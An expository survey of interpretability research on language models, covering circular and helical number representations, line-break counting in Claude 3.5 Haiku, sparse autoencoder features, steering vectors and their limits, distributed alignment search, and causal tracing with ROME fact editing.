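*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition to calculate months, although the circle would allow it to add angles. When asked for the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February a few layers later.

Their evidence comes from patching between tasks. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a prompt about months, the model tended to answer "February", about as reliably as it answers ordinary month questions. When they patched from month questions into addition problems, the model gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases (sometimes with an extra hundred, as in 114) and never a month. At this stage the model also distinguishes a sum of 3 from a sum of 15, although both mean March and would have the same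 position on a twelve-month circle.

The timing is consistent with this. The model combines the month and the offset at layer 18, at the last position of the prompt, but a circle for the answer appears at that position only from about layers 22 to 25.

This is compatible with the interventions on the circle, which changed the day at the input. A mechanism that adds 6 and 8 still needs the information that August is the eighth month, and this may come from the circle.

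It is also doubtful whether anything lies on the circle between the days. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moves Mistral's activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moves it towards Tuesday, and took this as a sign that the model represents time as continuous. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B with clock times. The shifts were real but never exceeded 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

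In another test, the model completed sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation for "Wednesday" halfway along the circle towards "Thursday" changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change along a direction outside the plane, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours. The model represents the time of day almost entirely outside the plane of the weekdays.

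Text that is uncertain between two days doesn't produce activations in the gaps either. For "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", activations stay near the angle of one of the two days and move towards the centre of the circle. In ordinary web text, activations for the same day were widely scattered, mostly because context shifted all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted that shift, seven separate clusters remained.

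The weekday circle is therefore better described as seven points in a plane than as a continuous curve. This may be specific to weekdays rather than true of circular features in general, since there is no day between Monday and Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour to later work.

### Helices for numbers

Numbers have an order but no cycle, so one might expect them to lie on a plain line. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a line combined with several circles. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, of which the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. The activation at a number a is roughly a fixed matrix times the list

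a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

With one value of T this would be an ordinary helix, a curve that turns as it climbs. With four it is a helix that turns at four speeds at once. (For whole numbers the circle with T = 2 shrinks to two points, even and odd, so that part is an ordinary feature with one direction.)

The different speeds make sense if the representation is noisy. For 47 + 38, the numbers are at 169.2° and 136.8° on the circle with period 100, and their sum, 306°, corresponds to 85. Each number takes up only 3.6° on this circle, so an error of 10° shifts the answer by about 3. On the circle with period 10, the angles are 252° and 288°. They add up to 540°, or 180° after a full turn, which corresponds to a last digit of 5. Each digit takes up 36° on this circle, so the same 10° error is too small to change the digit. Together, the two circles give an answer that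 is near 85 and ends in 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark also suspect that models use circles for accuracy, and they compare the circles to decimal digits and a plain line to a slide rule.

To test whether the models use this structure, they ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and inserted different versions of the activation for the right number. The table shows how much each version raised the logit of the correct answer at its best layer.

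| Inserted at the first number | Rise in the correct logit |
|---|---|
| The actual activation | 8.34 |
| The fitted helix (nine terms) | 7.21 |
| The circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The first nine principal components | 6.13 |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix beats the same number of principal components, although these capture at least as much of the variance. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. The formula is incomplete, though, because the helix did worse than the principal components when the task was to multiply a number by 1.5, scoring 5.16 against 6.65.

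In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy both helices to the last position. MLP blocks 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later blocks turn it into an answer. What happens inside blocks 14 to 18 is less clear. Adding angles requires

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and no weighted sum of the inputs can produce these products. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLP blocks use such identities but couldn't isolate the computation. Feucht and colleagues narrowed the search in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons at layer 18, about 0.2% of that MLP block. The neurons form separate clusters, and each cluster computes the sum for one period. Llama uses the same neurons for months, weekdays and hours, which is why a sum of months has base-10 periods and no period of 12.

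### Counting characters to the end of a line

Source code, old emails and court rulings often break their lines at a fixed width. A language model that predicts such text has to predict the line breaks too, although it receives tokens rather than letters. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first published online in October 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues worked out how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In their main example, lines hold up to 50 characters, the current line has reached 42, and the next word is "aluminum". Predicting whether the line breaks here requires the current character count, the line width and the length of the next word.

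Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each number of characters so far, from 1 to 150. The averages traced a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of its variance. A linear probe after one of the first layers still predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, because some weighted sum of the coordinates rises steadily with the count. The probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show that the count is a direction.

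A curve in six dimensions is a better way to store 150 counts than a straight line or 150 orthogonal directions. On a straight line, neighbouring counts must be far enough apart to be distinguishable despite noise, so the vector for 150 would have to be about 150 times as long as the vector for 1, and the transformer's normalisation would largely undo differences in length. Orthogonal directions would use far too many dimensions. The curve keeps all the vectors at similar lengths and still separates neighbours. Along it, similarity falls and then rises again with distance. The vector for 60 is similar to those for nearby counts, points away from those somewhat further off, and is slightly similar again to those beyond. Gurnee and colleagues show that the same pattern appears in the best low-dimensional approximation of an ideal code in which each count's vector is similar only to those of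 its neighbours.

The curve is the sum of several attention heads' outputs. A head in the first layer attends to the last line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Its output amounts to a number of tokens times an average length of about four characters, adjusted for long or short tokens. Each head's outputs lie almost on a straight line, but their sum curves because different heads respond at different distances from the break. Five heads in the first layer give an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across two layers give 0.97.

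**The comparison.** The tokens for line breaks carry the width of the line they end, on a curve similar to the one for the count. An attention head decides how much to attend to an earlier token by taking a dot product between a query vector from the current token and a key vector from the earlier one. To see why curves help, simplify both to circles, with count i at angle ωi and width k at angle ωk. If the head's weights rotate the query by an angle φ, the dot product is

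cos(ω(k − i) − φ)

This is largest when k − i = φ/ω. A head with φ/ω = 8 attends most strongly to the line break when eight characters are left, whether the lines hold 50 characters or 120. If count and width were represented along straight lines instead of curves, the dot product would be proportional to i·k. The product i·k is 42 × 50 = 2,100 with eight characters left and 30 × 150 = 4,500 with 120 left, so no threshold on the dot product could detect the end of a line.

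Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this and call them boundary heads. In the residual stream, the vectors for counts and widths are only weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After multiplication by a boundary head's query and key weights, the cosine is close to 1 for pairs in which the width slightly exceeds the count. A random head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern. One boundary head isn't enough to distinguish every number of characters left, because its output is about the same with 5 left as with 17. The model uses several with different offsets, and the sum of their outputs gives a distinct position for each number.

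**The decision.** Late in the network, the number of characters left, r, and the length of the next word, w, lie in nearly orthogonal subspaces and on only slightly curved lines. The activation is roughly the sum of the two, so each pair (r, w) has its own place on something like a flat grid. The word fits if

r − w ≥ 0

and the boundary r = w is a straight line across that grid. In the example r is 50 − 42 = 8, and "aluminum" with its space and full stop needs 10 characters, so the model breaks the line. "Tin" would need 5 and would fit. On real text, a flat boundary fitted to the average activations distinguishes breaks from other tokens with an AUC of 0.91. (An AUC of 0.5 would be chance and 1 would be perfect.) By this stage the model has turned a comparison between two curved quantities into a question that a linear classifier can answer.

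The interventions support this account. Ablating the subspace for the count greatly increased the model's errors when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise. In the aluminum example, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the average activation for a count of 42 with the averages for other counts. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Changing the represented number of characters remaining also controlled the prediction.

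Gurnee and colleagues could also disrupt the model's line-break prediction by changing its input. Some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in git diffs (listings of changes to code). When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum text without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted the break correctly. Most of 180 other two-character strings had moderate effects and left the break as the top prediction. The most disruptive strings came largely from code and tended to draw the most attention away.

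Gurnee and colleagues didn't establish how the model combines the lengths of earlier lines into one estimate of the line width, or how it handles a next word that consists of several tokens.

### The same curve in open models

Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights, so outsiders can't rerun these experiments. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looks for the same structure in models that anyone can download, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. The table shows how often each model predicted a line break when one was due, how well a linear probe read the position at the best layer, and the share of the variance between positions that three principal components captured.

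| Model | Breaks predicted | Probe R² (layer) | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 (11) | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 (5) | 95.3% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 (6) | 97.4% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 (3) | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (four sizes) | 0.363 (6) | 78.8% |

The curve reappears in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, where the average activations wind through the first two components at a nearly constant rate, making about one turn over the whole line. Pythia-410m predicts far more line breaks than the larger GPT-2 XL, so size isn't the main factor, and T-Tech suspects differences in training data. Unlike in Claude, the position was never most readable in the first two layers.

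The rest of the mechanism is untested in these models. T-Tech reports no boundary heads and no interventions, and every document had the same width, so the models never had to adapt to a new one. A readable count also isn't enough for a model to predict line breaks well. The probe does slightly better on the smaller of the two Pythia models, which predicts only about half as many breaks as the larger one.

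### How sparse autoencoders tile a curve

Before they found the curve, Gurnee and colleagues saw a family of ten features from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Each feature was active on one stretch of the line. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters, the next between about 45 and 65, and the stretches got longer towards the end. At most character counts, two features were active at once. Together, the ten rebuilt the curve quite closely, with slight kinks like those in a chain of short segments.

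A sparse autoencoder breaks up a curve because its training penalises total activity. Take a circle of radius 1 and a dictionary with four directions, at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. (There are four because activities can't be negative.) These can rebuild every point on the circle, but a point at 45° needs an activity of 0.71 in each of two features, or 1.41 in total. A direction pointing straight at it would need only 1. With n evenly spaced directions, the worst point costs

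1 / cos(π/n)

which is 1.08 for 8 directions and 1.02 for 16. The penalty therefore favours many directions around the circle over the few that would span its plane, with less and less to gain from each addition.

Seven directions, one for each day, are enough to represent the days of the week. Each would look like an ordinary feature that is active on "Monday" or on "Tuesday", and the circle would be visible only in the angles between them. On an ideal circle, the directions for neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62, while those for days three apart have one of −0.90. Engels and colleagues therefore had to group similar directions before they could see the shape.

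A list of the ten count features and all their interactions with the width features can correctly describe what a boundary head does, but "rotate one curve against the other" is much shorter. Gurnee and colleagues call the difference a "complexity tax". However, they found the curve only because they had the features. Their first attempts, which used only probes and patching, failed partly because they had trained probes for quantities that the model doesn't represent separately. Automatic feature labels aren't enough to find such structure either, since T-Tech found that they often missed the role of position features in open models.

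Another worry is that a larger dictionary could cut the same curve into ever finer pieces, so the number of features would depend on the dictionary's size. In Claude, dictionaries of three sizes divided the character count in much the same way, although some features split further by line width. It is unclear whether other curves would be divided as consistently. Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable features with several dimensions, and couldn't tell whether models have few such features or the method misses most of them.

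### Onion codes

The strongest departure from a single direction comes from small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and store all the information they carry forward in one vector. Lee and colleagues report that Csordás and colleagues (2024) found networks of this type that encode tokens in concentric layers, where direction represents the token and magnitude represents its position in the sequence.

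A simplified example shows why this is different. Suppose a network stores a token in first position with size 1 and a token in second position with size 0.1, and that there are only two tokens, A and B, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). The four possible sequences are then

AA = (1.1, 0), AB = (1, 0.1), BA = (0.1, 1), BB = (0, 1.1)

All four points lie on one straight line. The second token alternates A, B, A, B along the line, so no linear probe can read that token. A decoder has to find the larger contribution first, subtract it, and read the second token from what is left.

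Olah's reply works for the other three cases. Days lie in a plane, numbers in a space of about nine dimensions and character counts in one of about six, and each feature can be one term in a sum of features. The reply fails for the onion, even though the onion also lies in a small subspace. In a linear code, a longer vector means more of the same feature, but in the onion example, making the vector for A ten times longer moves A from second place to first. Giving each feature a larger subspace doesn't help, because the two positions share the same directions.

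So far, onion codes are a counterexample only for a narrow class of networks. Lee and colleagues list them only for gated recurrent units, an older recurrent design, and not for any transformer. They are less useful in a transformer, which doesn't have to pack a whole sequence into one vector.

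## Steering in a straight line: directions that change their meaning or their effect

A steering vector moves every activation by the same amount in the same direction. If a feature's values lie on a curve, moving far enough in a straight line will take the activation off that curve, so steering is a practical test of how far the linear assumption holds.

### How to make a steering vector

The standard recipe is contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery and colleagues introduced in 2024. It starts with pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they show the target behaviour. To get a vector for short-sightedness, for example, both prompts offer $10 now or $100 in a week. One ends with the letter of the answer that takes the $10, the other with the letter of the answer that waits. Researchers record the residual stream at that letter, in one layer, and average the differences over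 many pairs:

s = average of (a⁺ − a⁻)

The steering vector s is the mean activation for the behaviour minus the mean activation for its opposite. Steering adds λs to the activations at the same layer at every step of text generation, where λ is the steering strength.

Let m be the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. If the later layers respond to changes in h with a constant slope w, then

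m(h + λs) = m(h) + λ(w·s)

The added term doesn't depend on h, so the same vector should have the same effect on every prompt, and doubling its strength should double the effect. This prediction assumes both a linear code and a linear response, and it can fail if either assumption is wrong.

### Why some behaviours are hard to steer

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering vectors on Llama 2-7B-Chat with 36 multiple-choice datasets, each containing 1,000 questions about one behaviour. Braun computed each vector from 250 questions at layer 13 of 32 and tested it on 500 others. Tan and colleagues had already found that steering on these datasets works on average, but that it barely changes some behaviours and moves the model the wrong way on a significant share of individual questions. A second model, Qwen-14B-Chat, was hard to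 steer on largely the same behaviours, so the cause seems to lie more in the datasets than in any one model. Part of the unreliability arises because models favour certain answer tokens (such as "A" over "B") even when the training pairs are balanced.

Braun found that two geometric measures of the training activations predict how well a steering vector will work. One is the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the steering vector. Suppose two pairs have the differences (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2). The steering vector is their average, (1, 0), and each difference has a cosine of 0.98 with it. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) give the same steering vector, but their cosines with it are only 0.32, so it describes these pairs badly.

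The other measure is how well the vector separates the two classes of activations. Project all of them onto the steering direction and compute

d′ = (distance between the class means) / (standard deviation within the classes)

Behaviours with a higher d′ are easier to steer.

Braun concludes that steering vectors are unreliable because one fixed shift is too simple for behaviours that the model represents non-linearly. The measures are consistent with this explanation, but also with a linear feature mixed with unrelated differences between the answers. In the example with low cosines, both pairs contain the same step of 1 along the first coordinate. That step could be the feature, and the second coordinate could reflect the unrelated differences.

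A low d′ is also ambiguous, because the classes may still be separable along another direction. Suppose the class means differ by (1, 1), and activations within each class have a standard deviation of 5 along the first coordinate and 0.2 along the second. Along the difference of means, d′ is 0.4 and the classes mostly overlap. Along the second coordinate, d′ is 5 and a linear probe would separate the classes almost perfectly. Here the difference of means is a poor choice of direction, and a different one might work.

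Braun also compared seven ways of writing the training prompts. The resulting vectors pointed in clearly different directions for the same behaviour but worked about equally well overall. This can happen without each behaviour having one true direction, because the formula above contains only w·s. Two vectors with the same component along w therefore have the same effect on the answer, however much they differ otherwise.

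### Directions that drift over a conversation

A vector that works on isolated questions may fail later in a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction for factuality in Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes-or-no questions with both possible answers and trained a logistic regression on the activations at the answer token to tell factual from non-factual answers.

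They first told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two example questions with false answers. Along the original direction, false answers to new questions now scored as more factual than true ones. Perhaps the regression had learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. They therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, so that the new direction had to track the truth whether the model was told to answer truthfully or falsely.

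The new direction still flipped in longer conversations, but only for some content. Lampinen and colleagues replayed two scripts that Gemma had not written, one about whether the model is conscious and one in which it praises the power of chakras and finally describes itself as a god. General science questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, mostly stayed on the correct side, while questions about the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?", changed sides. The share of questions the model answered correctly followed a similar pattern.

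| Questions about | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The change can reverse quickly. In a script where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the scores flipped back and forth as the speaker changed. A final turn in which the model criticised its own claims about chakras moved the scores much of the way back. When Gemma itself took part in the conversation about consciousness, the results were similar to those from the replay, while stories that were clearly science fiction had much less effect. The flip was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter one.

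None of this rules out a linear code. In the formula h ≈ b + Σ aᵢdᵢ, a direction dᵢ can stay fixed while a statement's strength along it, aᵢ, changes. If the direction stands for "true according to the role the model is playing", its meaning never changed, and "factual" was the wrong label, much as "black" was in Othello-GPT. Lampinen and colleagues favour a role-play explanation. A lie detector built on this direction would still fail, because it has to classify statements correctly in the middle of a conversation.

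A steering experiment is harder to explain by relabelling. Lampinen and colleagues used activations from just before the answer to find a direction that pushes the model towards "yes" when there is no earlier conversation. Adding the same vector after the conversation about chakras pushed the model towards "no", but adding it after the one about consciousness still pushed it towards "yes". The effect reversed in only one of two conversations, and the vector came from a different token position than the factuality direction, so the experiment doesn't establish that the drifting direction controls the answers.

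### From 300 to 700 along a curve

Side effects of steering are hard to measure for behaviours like honesty, because nobody knows exactly what the steered output should be. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) chose a task where the correct output is known. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn at random from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one closely match the distribution that generated the list.

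When the standard deviation is fixed at 100 and the mean rises from 300 to 700, the activations trace a smooth but strongly curved line. A linear classifier can still tell the nine tested means apart, with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last.

Sarfati and colleagues then pushed last-layer activations for a mean of 300 straight towards the average activation for 700. By the time the predicted mean reached 500, the distribution had become much wider than it should have been. When they instead moved the activations along a smooth curve fitted through the averages for the means in between, the standard deviation of the predictions stayed close to 100. Steering along the difference between two probe directions also widened the distribution. Following a gradually changing series of probe directions avoided this, but only between about 300 and 500.

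It is less obvious than it seems that a straight path should fail here. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

log p(x) = (μ/σ²)x − x²/(2σ²) + a constant

With σ fixed, this changes linearly with μ, apart from the constant, which softmax cancels. The logits are a linear function of the final activation, apart from the last normalisation. So if the model's predictions at 300 and 700 were exactly normal, the point halfway between their activations should give very nearly a normal distribution around 500 with the same width.

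The tails may explain the difference. Relative to the peak, the log-probabilities at x = 300, 500 and 700 are 0, −2 and −8 for a mean of 300, and −8, −2 and 0 for a mean of 700. Their averages are −4, −2 and −4, which is the correct shape for a mean of 500. If the model's tails were too heavy and never fell below −4, the averages would be −2, −2 and −2, and the prediction would be roughly flat from 300 to 700. Errors in probabilities too small to matter for either original prediction would then largely determine the shape of the averaged one.

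The model also produces wide predictions on its own. When the mean of a list changed from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers, the predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the predicted distribution widened and took about 300 tokens to narrow again.

Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether an activation is a sum of its features' contributions, a claim that the circle of weekdays did not contradict. They tried to predict the activations for new combinations of mean and standard deviation by adding a shift for one to a shift for the other, but the predictions were inaccurate. The formula for log p(x) may explain why. It adds terms proportional to μ/σ² and 1/σ², and raising the mean by 200 increases μ/σ² by 0.02 when σ is 100 but by only 0.005 when σ is 200. Adding shifts for μ/σ² and 1/σ² might have predicted the activations better than adding shifts for the mean and standard deviation.

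### Curveball steering

Following the curve was easy in this case because the researchers could generate activations for any mean they liked. Power-seeking has no such scale. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song et al., 2026) estimates the curve from examples of a behaviour and its opposite, using polynomial kernel principal component analysis (PCA). Ordinary PCA finds straight axes. The kernel version also uses squares and products of the coordinates, so a straight line in its space can be a curve in activation space. The method maps an activation into this space, moves it in the direction from the mean of one set of examples to the mean of the other, and maps it back approximately. It then adds back the part of the original activation that the mapping lost.

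Raval and colleagues compared this with adding a difference of means in two small models. For the first four behaviours, the table shows the rise in the probability of the multiple-choice answer that matches the behaviour. For the other four, it shows the rise in a score out of 100 that another language model gave to free text.

| Behaviour | Phi-3.5-mini: straight | Phi-3.5-mini: Curveball | Llama-3.2-1B: straight | Llama-3.2-1B: Curveball |
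|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 2.1% | 93.4% | 21% | 17% |
| Self-awareness | 0.6% | 25.4% | 14% | 24% |
| Power-seeking | 2.9% | 14.9% | 16% | 47% |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3% | 6.7% | 15% | 28% |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |

Curveball does better than straight-line steering in 10 of the 16 comparisons, does worse in 5 and ties in one. Seven of the 10 are on multiple-choice questions. On free text, which is closer to how people use these models, it does better three times and worse four times. A weak baseline could account for much of the largest gain, for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) in Phi-3.5-mini, because straight-line steering hardly changed any of that model's multiple-choice answers.

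The evidence that curvature explains the gains is also mixed. Raval and colleagues tested the two methods on artificial data whose curvature they could set. The methods did about equally well on nearly flat surfaces, but Curveball stayed much closer to strongly curved ones. For real activations, they show that different clusters of examples need different steering directions, so no single vector suits them all. But their detailed example is corrigibility in Llama-3.2-1B, where the single vector did better than Curveball.

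The method also needs more data. Raval and colleagues generated 8,000 to 10,000 example conversations per behaviour, compared with 250 questions for each of Braun's vectors. Fitting the kernel takes extra computation, and mapping activations into the kernel's space and back may slow down every token. Raval and colleagues tested no model above 4 billion parameters.

### Effects that come from the training objective

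Researchers can train a direction to have a large effect instead of computing it by averaging activations. In distributed alignment search (DAS), they run a model on two inputs, such as a positive and a negative film review, and copy only the part of the activation along a direction d from one run into the other. They then adjust d until the output matches the input that the copied part came from. A large effect seems to show that d represents the concept.

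On CausalGym, a benchmark for such methods, the median score of DAS is two to three times the score for copying the entire activation. This is strange, because DAS copies only part of the activation. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) tries to explain the difference.

Let Δ be the difference between the two activations and w the gradient of the output. If the changes are small enough for the gradient to predict their effects, copying everything changes the output by w·Δ, and copying the part along a unit vector d changes it by

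(w·d)(d·Δ)

Suppose the activations for two inputs differ by Δ = (1, 0), and a linear output has weights w = (1, 1). Copying the whole difference from one input to the other changes the output by 1. Copying only the component along the direction halfway between Δ and w changes it by 1.207, because this leaves out the perpendicular component, which would change it by −0.207. This partial copy also moves the activation by 0.354 along the second coordinate, where the two inputs don't differ.

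Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that the largest possible effect, as a multiple of the effect of the whole, is

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

when θ, the angle between Δ and w, is below 90°. At 45° this is 1.207, and at 79° it is about 3.1. In high-dimensional activations such large angles are common. On a sentiment task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the formula predicts a maximum of 3.14 at the last layer, and DAS reached 3.0. If w is at right angles to Δ, copying everything does nothing, yet the direction halfway between them still has an effect. A trained direction can therefore seem to locate a concept where the network makes no use of the difference between the inputs.

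They tested this on 90 tasks in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. At the last layer, DAS with its usual objective, which keeps rewarding larger effects, had a far larger effect than copying the whole activation on almost all tasks. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the objective, to match the effect of copying the whole activation. DAS also had a larger effect than the full copy at most sites inside the network, including some where the full copy had no significant effect. An exception was a task with twenty possible names as answers, where even the best single direction had a smaller effect than the full copy.

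A plain difference of means is not optimized for a larger effect. If every pair of inputs changes the activation along the same direction, copying only the part along the difference of means has the same effect as copying the whole activation. An inflated effect may even be welcome to someone who only wants to control a model, but it is a problem when the size of the effect is used as evidence of what the model does by itself.

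### The useful range

Linear steering often works. Panickssery and colleagues steered two Llama 2 chat models on seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, and found meaningful effects in multiple-choice answers and in free text scored by GPT-4. At strengths of 1 and −1, the models lost only a couple of percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Braun documents the method's failures at length but still thinks some features follow a direction closely enough over a useful range to justify using it.

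Steering works only within a limited range of strengths. A small addition may do nothing because the activation lies on a plateau, and a large one degrades the text. The best strength, λ, can also vary between prompts, so a single value may be too weak for some and too strong for others. A vector also loses most of its effect when added at a layer far from the one where researchers computed it.

The range also depends on the context. Tan and colleagues found that steering had weaker effects when they added instructions that were absent from the prompts used to train the vectors. The vectors generalised best to prompts where the model already tended to show the behaviour. Overlap between features also limits steering. For example, steering towards positive sentiment makes models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

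The more a feature curves between the starting point and the target, the further a straight path between them gets from the curve. On a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of a straight line between two points 20° apart is 0.015 from the circle. For points 90° apart, the gap is 0.29. For opposite points, the midpoint is the centre of the circle, which is equally far from every value of the feature.

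## Locating a fact or a task: does finding the place identify a module?

A part of a network can be essential to a function without being a module for it, because ablating it may damage other functions just as much. Researchers who locate a behaviour in a network usually test whether the part they found matters to that behaviour, but less often test whether it matters as much to other behaviours, or whether other parts matter to this one too.

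### Tracing and editing a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, stores facts such as the location of the Space Needle. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all the activations.
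2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. In the restoration run, they add the noise again but put back one saved activation, at one layer and one token. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that activation carried information that the prediction depends on.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream only at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when they process its last token, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt.

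They tested this by changing the weights. An MLP block's second matrix, W, multiplies the vector k that comes out of the nonlinear function. One can think of W as a memory in which k is a key and Wk is the value stored under it. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) overwrites one entry, for instance to move the Space Needle to Paris. To get the key k\*, the researchers run the model on 50 short random texts that end in "Space Needle" and average the vectors k at the last token. To get the new value v\*, they search by gradient descent for an MLP output that makes the model predict "Paris", with a penalty for changing how it completes "Space Needle is a". They then replace W with

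W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

where C summarises which keys are common in Wikipedia text. Multiplying this matrix by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output shifts by (v\* − Wk\*) times

s = k\*ᵀC⁻¹k / k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*

If s is 0.05, the edit changes the other key's output 5% as much as it changes the output for the Space Needle. The edit is therefore more local when the keys are more distinct.

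Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a test set of false facts, to measure how well edits work. The first two columns of the table show how often the edited GPT-2 XL gives the new answer a higher probability than the true one. The last column shows how often it still gives the true answer the higher probability for similar subjects, which the edit should not affect.

| Method | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
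|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME's edits carried over to paraphrases and lowered performance on similar subjects by only 2.7 points. This is fairly good evidence that one can change a fact locally. But the edits work in only one direction. Changing the model's output about the Space Needle doesn't change its output about Seattle's landmark; changing the latter takes a second edit.

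### The traced layer and the best layer to edit

ROME's success seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found where facts are stored. Meng and colleagues had averaged over many facts and found that both the tracing effects and the quality of the edits peaked in the middle layers. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared the two one fact at a time, using 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J completes correctly. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, an edit should work best at the layers where that fact has a large tracing effect.

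The tracing effect is the share of the probability lost to noise that restoration recovers. For the Space Needle, noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, so a restoration that brings it back to 0.462 has an effect of one half. Edit success is similarly the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that the edit achieves.

At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Many facts had their largest tracing effects at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but edits at layers 4 to 9 still changed them.

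These percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat. ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer then explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing effects added at most 3.2 points, in an artificial task where the edit had to restore the right answer on the same noisy input that causal tracing uses.

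Their explanation is that a transformer accumulates information about a subject over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact. If so, tracing identifies the layers that carry a fact in the unedited model, but storing a new fact may also work at other layers. Tracing still helped show which token to edit, since it pointed to the subject's last token, where edits work better on average than at other tokens.

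Later work has mostly confirmed the gap. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites a follow-up that found it in more models, and proposes using gradients to choose the layer instead. The traced layer for a given fact is also unstable. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing put the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for a third wording, though these are only a handful of examples. *Moir* (2026) reports that instruction tuning moved the average peak in a Qwen3 model from layer 8 to layer 14.

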